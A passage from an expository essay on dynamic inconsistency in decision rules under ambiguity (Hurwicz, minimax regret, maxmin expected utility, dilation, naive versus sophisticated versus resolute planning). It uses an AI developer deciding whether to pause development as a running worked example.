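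Working backward also gives the wrong score for a plan. After the alarm, continuing scores 30. If the developer replaces the alarm branch with this figure, "build through" seems to yield either 100 or 30 and scores 65, although it scored 50 when the developer considered all three states together. Giang calls a rule *sequentially consistent* if both methods always give the same score. The Hurwicz rule fails this test. An option that yields 0 in some states and 1 in others scores α. Suppose news will separate some, but not all, of the states in which it yields 0 from the rest. One branch then scores 0 and the other still scores α. Applying the rule to those two scores gives α × α, which equals α only if α is 0 or 1.

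*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* mentions more flexible rules, in which the weights on the best and worst payoffs change with the size of those payoffs or the gap between them. Giang's theorem also covers these rules, provided that the score changes smoothly and never falls when the best or worst payoff rises. The only sequentially consistent ones belong to a family that compares payoffs with a fixed threshold, with maximin and maximax as its extremes. Any steady compromise between the best and worst cases is therefore sequentially inconsistent.

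### Several probability models

The plain Hurwicz rule takes no account of how reliable an alarm is. If a developer's test gave a hundred true alarms for every false one, the scores would be the same as if most of its alarms were false. *α-maxmin expected utility* uses such information when it is available. The planner has a set of probability models, calculates a plan's expected payoff under each, and scores the plan as

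α × (highest expected payoff over the models) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff over the models).

*Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) attributes the idea to a second paper that Hurwicz wrote in 1951. The rule is ordinary expected utility when there is a single model, and the Hurwicz rule when the models include every possible assignment of probabilities. At α = 0, it is the cautious rule used by the planner with the urn, which economists call maxmin expected utility. Many authors, as in *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020), instead use α as the weight on the lowest figure, so that α = 1 means complete caution.

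A little optimism can make a large difference to such a score. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* compares one action whose expected payoff lies between 4.8 and 6 with another whose expected payoff lies between 4.7 and 950. A completely cautious planner takes the first because its lowest expected payoff is 0.1 higher. With any α above about 0.0001, she takes the second.

The developer can still reverse its plan under this changed rule. In one example, the payoffs are the same as in the alarm example, and the developer has two models. Under model J, an alarm has a chance of 0.5 and is true with a chance of 0.9. Under model K, both chances are 0.1. The developer updates each prior separately.

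| | Model J | Model K | Score at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test: pause on an alarm | 60 | 92 | 76 |
| Before the test: continue on an alarm | 53 | 95.4 | 74.2 |
| After an alarm: pause | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After an alarm: continue | 6 | 54 | 30 |

Pausing now is still worth 55, so the developer ranks the conditional pause first before the test but drops it after an alarm. With these models, the reversal occurs for any α between about 0.29 and 0.67. As under minimax expected regret, the model that makes an alarm unlikely, here model K, has little effect on the comparison before the test and much more after an alarm.

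The Hurwicz rule would keep the pause if an alarm had more than a two-thirds chance of being true under every model. Continuing after an alarm would then be worth less than 20 under all of them, so pausing would rank first at any α.

Plain maximin is immune to these reversals, but maxmin expected utility is not, as Siniscalchi's urn showed. An expected payoff averages over the branches, so a model that is bad for a plan in one branch may make up for it in another. In the urn, fewer blue balls would mean more green ones, which protects the plan to bet on blue until the planner learns that the ball is not green. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) finds a related problem in statistics, where a procedure chosen for its worst-case guarantee before the data arrive may give advice that is not credible afterward.

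### Evidence that widens the range

Updating a set of models can also produce *dilation*, in which evidence widens the range of probabilities for an event whatever the evidence turns out to be. Grünwald and Halpern take an example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. Let c be the chance that the second toss matches the first. Before the first toss, the chance that the second will land heads is

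½ × c + ½ × (1 − c) = ½,

whatever c is. If the first toss lands heads, the chance becomes c, and if it lands tails, the chance becomes 1 − c. Suppose the planner knows only that c lies between 0.1 and 0.9. She begins with a chance of exactly 0.5, and after either result she has a range from 0.1 to 0.9. If c could be anything, the range would run from 0 to 1. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) calls dilation unintuitive because new information ought to make a forecast more precise.

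The effect of dilation on a choice depends on α. Suppose a bet pays 100 if the second toss lands heads. The bet is worth 50 before the first toss and 10 + 80α after either result of that toss. If the alternative is a certain 55, a planner prefers the 55 at the start but switches to the bet after either result if her α is above 0.5625. If the alternative is a certain 45, she prefers the bet at the start but switches to the 45 after either result if her α is below 0.4375.

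Dilation also explains why the developer planned to pause but then wanted to continue whichever of the two reports arrived. Before the report, the chance of danger was 0.55 under both of the developer's models, C and D. After either report, it was 0.6 under one model and 0.1 under the other. Under α-maxmin, pausing is worth 55 before the report and continuing is worth 45. Afterward, pausing is worth 10 + 50α and continuing is worth 40 + 50α. Continuing is then 30 points better at every α from 0 to 1, so the developer drops the pause.

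A developer is exposed to dilation only if it cannot rule out that its test has no bearing on the danger. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) reports a theorem by Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman that if prior-by-prior updating produces dilation, the set of models, including their mixtures, must contain one in which the event and the evidence are independent. In the coin example, this is the model with c = ½. An equal mixture of C and D is also such a model, because it leaves the chance of danger at 0.55 after either report.

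Other ways of updating can give narrower ranges. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* proves that the range from prior-by-prior updating always contains the ranges from Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) cites dilation as one reason to study updating methods that can narrow the range. A planner can also decide in advance to ignore the news, and Grünwald and Halpern showed that for some sets of models this is the best policy by the minimax criterion.

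## What can a planner do who foresees the reversal?

A planner who will later want to abandon her plan can respond in several ways. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz contrasted naive and sophisticated planning for people whose tastes change, and Peter Hammond took up the contrast in 1976. A *naive* planner follows whichever plan ranks best at each point and does not foresee that the ranking will change. A *sophisticated* planner predicts her later choices and picks, in Strotz's words as Siniscalchi quotes them, "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended *resolute* choice, in which a planner adopts the plan that ranks best at the start and carries it out because she adopted it.

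The potential addict in Hammond's example would most like to try a drug and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become addicted. But once he has tried the drug, he will prefer to keep taking it. If he is naive he becomes an addict, but if he is sophisticated he foresees the change in his preferences and never starts. A developer who plans to build and then pause faces a decision tree of the same shape.

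### The three procedures in the developer's case

The naive developer compares all three plans, finds that "build then pause" has the lowest maximum regret, and builds. It then compares the two remaining plans, finds that "build through" now has the lower maximum regret (30 against 40), and keeps building instead of pausing.

The sophisticated developer reasons backward from the end of the tree. It works out that after the build it would choose "build through", so it rules out "build then pause" as *unachievable*, meaning that it could carry out the plan but would not. Of the two remaining plans, "pause now" has a largest regret of 55 and "build through" has 60, so the developer pauses now.

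The resolute developer builds and then pauses. The table gives every regret against the original menu.

| Planner | What the developer does | Payoff if hard | Payoff if easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Builds, meaning to pause, and then builds through | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Sophisticated | Pauses now | 60 | 45 | 55 |
| Resolute | Builds, then pauses | 30 | 60 | 40 |

The naive developer ends up with the plan that it ranked last at the start. The sophisticated developer avoids that, but its largest regret is 55, which is 15 points more than the resolute developer's. Suppose the sophisticated developer could use a device that forces the pause after the build but lowers the payoff by k points in every state. The bound plan would yield 30 − k or 60 − k, so its largest regret would be 40 + k. This is below 55 for any k under 15, so the sophisticated developer would accept a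 loss of up to 15 points in every state to bind itself.

Foresight doesn't always make a planner more cautious. If an early pause were worth 35 instead of 45 when alignment is easy, its largest regret would be 65. The developer would still rank "build then pause" first and later drop the pause. A sophisticated developer would therefore build through, as the naive one does, but without ever planning to pause.

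The same happens under the Hurwicz rule. In the example with an alarm, the conditional pause scores 60 at α = 0.5, but a sophisticated developer knows that it would ignore the alarm. It therefore chooses between "pause now", which scores 55, and "build through", which scores 50, and pauses. With α between 0.55 and 1, "build through" scores more than 55, so the developer builds and intends to ignore any alarm.

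Foresight can also lead a procrastinating student either to study from the start or to give up studying altogether. Halpern and Leung note that a sophisticated student would know that she will not study on the second day if she plays on the first. With the earlier numbers, her largest regret is 8 if she studies on both days and 9 if she plays on both, so she starts studying at once. If the reward for excelling is 9 instead of 10 and the penalty for doing badly is 5 instead of 7, her largest regret is 8 if she studies on both days and 6 if she plays on both. She then plays on both days, without ever planning to study on the second.

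### Why a sophisticated planner may refuse free information

A sophisticated planner treats her later choices as facts she must plan around. Strotz wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". Hayashi concedes that a planner modelled this way looks "somewhat schizophrenic", and critics have objected that economics normally treats one person as one agent.

Siniscalchi defines sophistication by the planner's preferences at the start over whole decision trees, which shows that the idea does not require several selves. In his urn example with a prize of 1 for a green ball, the planner wants at the start to bet on blue, but she will bet on amber when the time comes. If she is sophisticated, she would be glad to lose the option of betting on amber and would not mind losing the option of betting on blue. An observer who knew both preferences could infer that she expects to bet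 on amber.

Siniscalchi also gives the planner a safe alternative at the start, which pays 1/2 if the ball is amber or blue and 1 if it is green. Its lowest expected payoff is 1/2. A sophisticated planner takes it. A naive planner ends up betting on amber, for which the lowest expected payoff is 1/3, and a resolute planner bets on blue, for which it is 2/3.

Sophisticated planners may turn down free information, which critics often call paradoxical. For example, the developer who planned to pause would continue after either report X or report Y. If it is sophisticated and can make a final decision before the report arrives, it will pause without reading the report. It would give up as much as 10 points to avoid reading it, because its expected regret beforehand is 45 for pausing and 55 for continuing. Siniscalchi attributes the refusal to having to choose after reading the report. If the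 developer could read the report and still be held to the pause, it would have no reason to refuse it.

### Whether unachievable plans stay on the menu

A regret-minimizer who strikes out a plan will not carry it out, but she must still decide whether to keep measuring regret against it. This question does not arise for other rules.

In the three-plan example it makes no difference, because "build then pause" is not the best plan in either state, so regret is never measured against it. Suppose a third state in which the finished system would show researchers how to solve alignment if they paused to study it.

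| Plan | Alignment hard | Alignment easy | Solvable by study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause now | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Build then pause | 30 | 60 | 110 |
| Build through | 0 | 100 | 80 |

At the start, the largest regrets are 65 for "pause now", 40 for "build then pause" and 60 for "build through". After the build, they are 40 for pausing and 30 for building through, so the developer would again drop the pause. A sophisticated developer must therefore choose between pausing now and building through. If regret is still calculated with "build then pause" on the menu, the largest regrets are 65 for pausing now and 60 for building through, so the developer builds through. If "build then pause" is removed, the best payoff in the third state falls from 110 to 80. The largest regrets are then 55 for pausing now and 60 for building through, so the developer pauses now.

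Hayashi's model excludes unachievable plans. The planner works out where each available first step would lead, given what she will do later, and measures regret only against those outcomes. This fits his view of regret, which is that a planner cannot be wrong for failing to choose what she could not choose. She treats her later selves as people she does not control, so a plan is available to her only if they would choose to carry out their part.

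Halpern and Leung leave the question open. They describe a planner who keeps unachievable plans on the menu as sophisticated enough to know that her preferences may change, but not sophisticated enough to ignore plans she cannot stick to. A planner who removes those plans feels no regret about her inability to commit, but it isn't obvious that she should feel none. The developer in the third state loses 30 or 65 points because it cannot keep to a pause, and that loss is real whoever is to blame.

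Keeping the later pause on the menu can count only against pausing now. The developer drops the later pause because building through beats it by as much as 40, while it never beats building through by that much. At the start, the later pause ranked first with a largest regret of 40, so building through must have had a larger one, which can only have come from the comparison with pausing now. Building through's largest regret therefore stays at 60 whether or not the later pause is on the menu. As a result, the developer's regret at being unable to pause later becomes a reason not to pause at all.

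As a compromise for menus in general, Halpern and Leung suggest giving some plans less weight and multiplying the regrets measured against those plans by that weight. They had recently forgone options in mind, but the method also works for unachievable ones. In the three-state example, if "build then pause" has weight w, the largest regret of pausing now is the higher of 55 and 65w. The developer pauses now if w is below about 0.92.

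### The case for resolute choice

McClennen's argument for resolute choice is pragmatic. The sophisticated planner does worse than the resolute one by the standard both used to rank the plans at the start, and only because she expects that she would not carry out the better plan. If she uses a device to bind herself to it, she spends resources that the resolute planner keeps. McClennen concluded that adopting a plan can give a person a reason to carry it out, and that her later preferences should depend on the plan instead of being fixed in advance.

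The obvious objection is that when the time comes to pause, the developer has built the system, any benefit of the plan has already come, and the developer's own rule now ranks building through above pausing. Pausing would therefore mean choosing the option it considers worse. The objection also applies when the plan is made. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a prize for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, paid before the time for drinking. Someone who knows that she will have no reason to drink may be unable to form the intention. Likewise, a developer that knows it will have better reason to continue may be unable to intend to pause.

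David Gauthier, another philosopher, answered that reasons for forming an intention are also, within limits, reasons for acting on it. In the 1990s he argued that a person should carry on with a plan as long as she can expect to do better by it than if she had never adopted it, even if some other action would now be better still. He accepted that this supports keeping a promise that has benefited her, but not carrying out a threat that has failed to deter.

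By this test the resolute developer does well when there has been no news. Without the plan it would have paused at once, with a largest regret of 55, and with the plan its largest regret is 40. But the comparison depends on which options are included. If the only two are "pause now" and "build then pause", the best payoff is 60 in either state, and the largest regret is 15 for pausing now and 30 for building then pausing, which favours the early pause. The resolute outcome is also worse if alignment is hard, with a payoff of 30 instead of 60. This matters for accounts like that of the economist Gianna Lotito, who works with a general definition of resolute choice as reaching an outcome that Pareto-dominates the sophisticated one, so that it is better for at least one party and worse for none. Whether the developer's earlier and later selves both gain from the pause depends on which options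 they count.

The Hurwicz planner fails Gauthier's test after the alarm, because pausing then yields 20, while an immediate pause would have yielded 55. The plan was a good gamble by the developer's own scores, but it has turned out badly. A defender of resolute choice can say that the developer accepted this risk in return for a chance of 100, but under Gauthier's test the developer no longer seems bound by the plan.

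Regret-minimizers have a better reply. If the developer keeps "pause now" on the menu and no news has arrived, its rule still ranks the later pause first, so it does not act against its preferences. In such cases resolute choice and regret over the original menu recommend the same action. A Hurwicz planner cannot make this reply, because adding forgone options does not change that rule's scores. To keep to the pause after an alarm, it must give weight to a payoff that it knows it can't receive. None of these procedures settles whether a planner who reverses is irrational.

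### Resolve and binding devices

A resolute planner could still take the option she ruled out, but she declines to. A binding device removes that option or adds a penalty for taking it, so the planner keeps to the plan whether or not she still believes in it. Strotz discussed this kind of precommitment alongside sophisticated planning, and the standard image of it is Ulysses tied to the mast. Only a sophisticated planner has a use for a binding device, because a naive planner doesn't expect to need one and a resolute planner keeps to the plan without one.

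For a regret-minimizer, the timing of the device matters. Suppose the developer first installs a device that makes building through impossible, then decides whether to build. If it measures regret only against the remaining options, the largest regrets are 15 for pausing now and 30 for building and then pausing, so it pauses now. The device doesn't change the choice, because the sophisticated developer would have paused now without it. Building looked attractive only while building through was available, because the possible payoff of 100 gave the early pause a large regret.

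To gain the 15 points, the developer must bind itself in the same step as it builds, because afterwards it will no longer want to. A public promise or a contract that gives up "build through" in advance would work only if the developer kept counting the option it had given up. Such a developer would not have needed to bind itself, at least when no news arrives.

### Gathering evidence under maximin

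Several economists have worked out how foresight affects the timing of decisions. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2023) uses maximin over a set of probability models rather than regret. In one example, the head of a biotech company wants to establish that a drug works. She can launch it, drop it, or keep looking for proof at a constant cost. Proof can arrive only if the drug works, so the longer she searches without finding any, the less likely it is that the drug works. A planner with a single prior searches until her probability that the drug works falls to a threshold, and then drops it.

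The executive in this model has a range of priors, updates each one, and judges every strategy by the prior under which it does worst. If the whole range starts fairly high, her main fear is paying to search for evidence on a drug that doesn't work. The worst prior is then the lowest one, and she plans to stop when it reaches the threshold. As that moment approaches, she grows more afraid of dropping a drug that works. The worst prior is now the highest one, which is still above the threshold, so she keeps searching.

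In the model, the naive executive searches longer than she planned, and the overrun is the time between the lowest prior reaching the threshold and the highest reaching it. If proof of a working drug would arrive at an average rate of λ per year, each year without proof lowers the logarithm of the odds that the drug works by λ, whatever the prior. Priors from 0.5 to 0.8 correspond to odds from 1 to 4, so with λ = 1 the overrun is ln 4, or about 1.4 years. A wider range of priors would make it longer.

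A sophisticated executive foresees the overrun and may stop before it begins. Auster and colleagues find that if her range of priors is wide and searching is fairly cheap, she goes through a period of stopping at random, with a small chance of dropping the drug at each moment. She sets this chance so that her expected payoff is the same whether or not the drug works, which protects her against both fears. If she gets through this period without stopping, she returns to searching and continues for too long. She may therefore look either hasty or indecisive to an outsider. A wider range of priors makes both the early stopping and the late searching more pronounced, and spreads out her stopping times.

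Foresight also makes her more willing to launch at the outset, because searching is worth less now if her later selves will search badly. But when searching is expensive enough, the best plan involves no search, and the sophisticated executive can carry it out without any commitment.

The direction of the error depends on what the models disagree about. *Timing decisions under model uncertainty* (Auster and Kellner, 2023) also applies maximin, to a company deciding when to launch a product. Waiting improves the product but risks letting a competitor launch first. Under any one model, waiting is better as long as the payoff's percentage growth rate exceeds the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the competitor launches.

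If the models disagree only about the hazard, both naive and sophisticated companies launch as soon as any one model recommends it, which can be earlier than they originally planned. If the models also disagree about the payoff, the company's immediate decision depends on the model with the lowest current payoff. That model may favour waiting, so a naive company often launches too late. A sophisticated company launches early to prevent this delay, though it would rather wait a little if it could trust itself not to delay further. Auster and Kellner show that even a tiny disagreement about payoffs can move a naive company from launching too soon to launching much too late, while changing a sophisticated company's launch date only slightly.

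### Searching under minimax regret

Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, study minimax regret itself. A searcher faces n closed boxes, each of which holds a prize or nothing. She pays to open them one at a time, can stop whenever she likes, and may randomize her choices. She measures regret against someone who knows where the prizes are. The worst case for her is that at most one box holds a prize, because then she may search in vain or in the wrong places.

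Suppose that every box costs c to open and the prize is worth u, with u greater than (n + 1)c/2. A searcher who can commit herself starts with probability

(u − c) / (u + (n − 1)c/2)

and, if she starts, opens boxes until she finds a prize or runs out. After an empty box, though, she would like to reconsider. With three boxes, a prize of 10 and a cost of 2, the worst-case probabilities behind her plan give a 50% chance that there is a prize. By Bayes' rule this falls to 40% after one empty box. If she solves the two-box problem afresh, its worst case gives only about 36%. She is now more worried that there is nothing to find, so she draws a new lottery over whether to go on.

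The following figures apply their rules to this case. The last column gives the largest expected regret at the start.

| Searcher | Opens first box | Opens second if first is empty | Opens third if both are empty | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Naive | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 5.1 |
| Sophisticated | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 4.1 |

If all the boxes are empty, the committed searcher opens all three with probability 0.67, and the naive one with probability 0.39. The sophisticated searcher knows that she may give up later, so she makes up for it by starting more often. Here this recovers almost all of the loss. (The naive executive with the drug searched for too long, and the naive searcher here gives up too soon. Reversals have no built-in direction.)

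Foresight helps less when there are many boxes. With eight boxes and the same prize and cost, a searcher who can commit starts with probability 0.47. A sophisticated searcher who cannot commit opens none, because her later selves would give up too often for the first step to be worth its cost. Auster and Che prove that the largest number of boxes at which she will search is never higher than it would be if she could commit.

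They also find a case that requires no commitment. If the boxes are independent and each has the same unknown chance of holding a prize, the worst-case chance is c/u however many boxes remain. Finding a box empty therefore doesn't change the worst case, and a sophisticated searcher follows at each step the same rule that minimizes regret at the start.

### Which type of planner people are

These types are difficult to tell apart by their behavior. Naive and resolute planners make the same first move, so an experimenter needs to observe a later decision to distinguish them. A sophisticated planner may avoid that later decision, but so may someone who has no inconsistency to manage. In the three-plan example, an expected-utility developer who put the probability that alignment is hard above about 0.48 would also pause now.

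Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, found that most of their subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few were sophisticated. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task with two successive decisions about allocating money, and added myopic planners as a separate type.

Tests under ambiguity, where people do not know the probabilities, give different results. In a portfolio experiment, Georgalos (2016) could not reject Bayesian updating for half of his subjects. Most of those who were not neutral toward ambiguity were sophisticated, and only a few were naive or resolute. Another version, *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity*, reports that the data reject Bayesian updating for more than half of the subjects. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues also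 had people allocate money twice, with an ambiguous chance event after each decision. They paid for performance in one session but not the other, and sorted participants into myopic, resolute, sophisticated and expected-utility types.

Hey and Lotito found few sophisticated planners, while Georgalos found a majority, though only within part of his sample. The difference may come from the tasks, the kind of uncertainty or the way each study sorted its subjects. A developer's board differs from both experimental settings more than they differ from each other, so there is little basis for assuming that it would foresee its own reversal, or that it would keep to its plan if it did.

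## Does a reversal show that the rule is irrational?

A reversal shows that a decision rule cannot give a planner everything she might want. If she does not foresee the reversal, she can end up worse off whatever happens. If she foresees it and plans around it, she may turn down free evidence. If she sticks to her original plan anyway, her choices depend on things that can no longer happen. Critics have used each of these problems to argue that the rule is irrational. The first criticism is sound, but it applies more to the lack of foresight than to the rule. The other two are harder to answer.

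### Paying to end up where she began

Suppose the developer with the safety test uses the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.5 and is set to build through. It can give up 2 points to arrange a pause if an alarm sounds. The conditional pause then scores 58, against 50 for building through and 55 for pausing now, so the developer arranges it. If the alarm sounds, pausing scores 18. The developer can give up another 2 points to cancel the pause, and continuing then scores 26, so it cancels.

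| | No alarm | False alarm | True alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build through, no fees | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Pay twice and continue | 98 | 56 | −4 |
| Pay once and keep the pause | 98 | 18 | 18 |

The second row is worse than the first in every state. Decision theorists call such a result *dominated*. An argument that a rule leads to a dominated result is called a Dutch book or money-pump argument. This can happen without a swindler, since the fees could be the costs of writing a pause policy and later dismantling it.

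A regret-minimizer who drops forgone options from the menu can lose in the same way. In the three-plan example, a developer planning to build through would give up 2 points to switch to "build then pause", because that lowers its largest regret from 60 to 42. After the build, it would give up 2 more to switch back, because its largest regret is then 32 if it continues and 38 if it pauses. It finishes with −4 or 96 instead of 0 or 100. If "pause now" were still on the menu, it would refuse the second switch, which would raise its largest regret from 42 to 64.

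*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein 2008), a draft of the article published as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), gives an example in which a planner loses money by paying a single fee. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The planner scores plans by their lowest expected payoff. She can take a free bet that pays 10 on black or yellow. Alternatively, she can pay a small fee for a bet that pays 10 on yellow and, if she learns that the ball is not yellow, lets her choose between black and red. She pays the fee because she plans to choose red, which would give her a known 2/3 chance of winning. When she learns that the ball is not yellow, she chooses black, so she has paid for a bet she could have had for free.

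All of these planners are naive. A sophisticated developer would foresee the second payment and refuse the first, and a resolute one would pay once and keep the pause. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, his 2009 reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi agrees with them that naive choice is not rational and treats it as a form of bounded rationality. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, likewise considers Dutch book arguments the less threatening kind, because naivety can be criticized whatever rule the planner uses.

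That is only a partial defense of the rules, because someone who adopts the Hurwicz rule or minimax regret needs foresight or resolve to avoid the second payment. An expected-utility planner who updates by Bayes' rule never makes that payment, even if she is just as short-sighted, because her ranking does not change.

### Two theorems

In 1988 Peter Hammond proved the best-known theorem against rules that reverse. He assumed that a rule gives an answer in every finite decision tree. He also assumed that the choice at any point is the one the planner would make if the rest of the tree were the whole problem, and that two trees offering the same possible outcomes lead to the same outcomes. From these assumptions he derived a complete and transitive ranking of options that satisfies the independence axiom, under which mixing the same further prospect into two options, with the same probability,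 never changes their order. With a continuity condition added, the planner must maximize expected utility. (The second assumption is consequentialism in the narrow sense used so far. Hammond himself gave that name to the third.)

The Hurwicz developer chooses to pause on an alarm if it must commit itself before the test, but continues if it may wait until the alarm sounds. Both trees offer the same two plans. Pausing on an alarm has payoffs of 100, 20 and 20, and continuing has payoffs of 100, 60 and 0. Because the developer's choice between these plans depends on the tree, the developer violates Hammond's third assumption. A resolute developer satisfies the third assumption but violates the second, as does a regret-minimizer who keeps forgone options on the menu.

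Hammond's theorem proves that these rules are incompatible with its assumptions, but a defender of the rules can reject an assumption. According to Siniscalchi, when the odds are unknown, a theory can fully satisfy only two of three properties: consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and freedom in how cautious a planner may be. He regards the choice among them as a matter of preference that no standard of rationality settles.

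Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton's 1993 paper *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian* takes a different approach. According to Halpern and Leung, it shows that if a few axioms hold, only Bayesian beliefs can be dynamically consistent. One axiom concerns bets on two events, A and B, with the payoffs outside both events held fixed. If a planner finds a bet on A at least as good as a bet on B for one pair of winning and losing prizes, she must do so for every other pair. The rationale is that her preference reflects which event she considers more likely, and the size of the stake doesn't affect that.

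Minimax expected regret violates the axiom. Halpern and Leung show this with an example that has three states, whose best available payoffs are 20, 23 and 20. The planner has three probability models. The first gives the states probabilities of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, the second gives them 0, 0 and 1, and the third gives them 0.25, 0 and 0.75.

| Bet | Payoffs in states 1, 2 and 3 | Largest expected regret |
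|---|---|---|
| Small stake on state 1 | 10, 7, 5 | 15 |
| Small stake on state 2 | 7, 10, 5 | 15 |
| Large stake on state 1 | 20, 1, 5 | 16.5 |
| Large stake on state 2 | 1, 20, 5 | 16 |

With small stakes she is indifferent between the two bets, and with large stakes she prefers to bet on state 2. But state 2 is more likely than state 1 under the first model and less likely under the third, so she has no single belief that her bets could reveal. Someone who uses several models because she cannot choose between them has little reason to accept this axiom.

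### Risks already borne

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that consequentialism is the assumption to give up. For a planner who does not maximize expected utility, the value of one branch of a decision tree can depend on what the other branches contain. She has borne the risk of those branches, and Machina saw no reason for her to ignore that risk once it has passed.

His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The daughter wins the toss. The son points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, so she ought to toss again. She answers that he has had his chance. If she considered only what could still happen, she would keep tossing.

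Critics can accept the example of the mother but deny that it shows a rational choice can depend on branches that did not occur. If fairness matters to her, then a treat given after a fair toss is a different outcome from one given without a toss, and the payoffs should reflect that difference. Al-Najjar and Weinstein make the same point about regret in a footnote: if regret is included in the final payoffs, choices no longer depend on unavailable outcomes. Similarly, breaking a promise can have bad consequences after the alarm sounds, and a developer can count them without considering the branches that did not occur.

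Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argue that dropping consequentialism makes planners honour sunk costs. In their example, the planner again scores plans by their lowest expected payoff. She may first invest 3 points to raise her payoff on a yellow ball from 0 to 10. If the ball is not yellow, she is told so and bets on black or red, winning 10 if she is right. Without the investment, the plan to bet on black scores 3.33 and the plan to bet on red scores 0. With it, the plan to bet on red scores 3.67 and the plan to bet on black scores 0.33, so she invests and plans to bet on red. If the investment cost more than 3.33, she would not make it and would bet on black. A planner who keeps to her plans therefore bets differently in two situations with the same evidence and prizes, where the only visible difference is money she cannot recover.

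The label "sunk cost" is a little unfair. If the planner lost the 3 points but the yellow payoff stayed the same, she would still bet on black. She switches to red because of the 10 she would have won on yellow, since red and yellow together have a known chance of 2/3. The objection is that she bases her bet on a prize she can no longer win, and Machina replies that this is permissible. Siniscalchi doesn't find the example compelling, because giving up consequentialism just means letting choices depend on the rest of the tree. He is troubled, however, that a planner who receives the same information in two trees may perceive a different amount of ambiguity in each.

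Machina's reply is awkward for the Hurwicz developer. If the developer's payoffs already include everything it cares about, it is hard to explain why the 100 points it would have gained from silence should still count in favour of a pause.

### Paying to avoid free evidence

A sophisticated planner escapes the sure loss and can remain a consequentialist, but she may refuse evidence that costs nothing. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 why an expected-utility planner never has a reason to do so. Write V(a given e) for the expected payoff of action a after evidence e. If she decides without looking, she gets

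the highest, over all actions a, of the sum over e of P(e) × V(a given e).

If she looks first, she gets

the sum over e of P(e) × (the highest V(a given e) over all actions a).

The second figure cannot be lower, because after any evidence she can still take the action she would have taken without it.

The urn with 40 black balls is a small case in which this fails. A planner can either bet immediately, on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow", or first hear whether the ball is yellow. If it is yellow, she wins, and if not, she chooses between black and red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use this tree to show that she will avoid the news. Siniscalchi replies that the news is useless there even to someone who can commit to a plan in advance, since it adds no new bet. In his variant, a planner who decides without the news can bet only on "black or yellow" or on red alone, while one who hears it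 can bet on yellow whenever the ball is yellow. The table gives the lowest expected payoff of her best plan in each case.

| | Decide without the news | Hear it, bound to a plan | Hear it, free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Najjar and Weinstein's tree | 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Siniscalchi's variant | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 |

In the first tree she would give up as much as 3.33 points to avoid the news. In the second, the news would gain her 3.33 points if she could bind herself to a plan, but being free to choose afterward loses her the same amount, so she is indifferent. Siniscalchi therefore denies that refusing news shows an aversion to information. The planner is weighing the value of evidence against the value of commitment, and either can be larger. Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave minimax regret out of their critique, but the argument also covers minimax expected regret, because the best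 payoff in these trees is 10 in every state and that rule therefore ranks the plans in the same order.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that a smoker who throws away his cigarettes protects himself against a craving that he cannot reason away. They argue that a planner, by contrast, can change her decision rule if she sees that it will lead her to avoid evidence, because she made the rule to help her think. Siniscalchi answers that she has presumably had time to reconsider, and that if she keeps her preferences after reflection, a theorist has no standing to call them a mistake. He also sees no principled line between legitimate and illegitimate urges.

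Siniscalchi's answer may be enough for a person's private tastes, but it is less convincing for an AI developer, whose rule is a policy that its board can rewrite. The sophisticated developer with reports X and Y would give up as many as 10 points to avoid reading a report about danger. A board that found its rule had this effect would have good reason to look for another rule.

The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele took a middle position in 2016. They showed that Good's result does not hold under the plausible decision theories for planners with imprecise beliefs. They favoured theories that permit a planner to avoid free evidence over theories that require her to. By that test, maxmin expected utility and minimax expected regret do badly when combined with foresight and prior-by-prior updating. In the first tree, the planner strictly prefers ignorance, so her rule requires her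 to avoid the evidence.

### Briggs and Buchak

Philosophers have had much the same dispute about a theory that uses ordinary probabilities. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends *risk-weighted expected utility*. A planner starts with an option's worst payoff and adds the gain from each payoff to the next higher one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least the higher payoff. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the planner gives uncertain gains less weight than expected utility does, so she is averse to risk in a way the payoffs alone do not capture.

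Such a planner can violate Savage's postulate P2, also called the sure-thing principle. Suppose that r(p) = p², that an alarm has a chance of 0.2, and that a developer gets 60 if there is no alarm. After an alarm, pausing yields 60 for certain, while continuing yields 100 with a chance of 0.8 and otherwise 0. The plan to pause is worth exactly 60 beforehand. The plan to continue is worth

60 × 0.96² + 40 × 0.16² ≈ 56.3,

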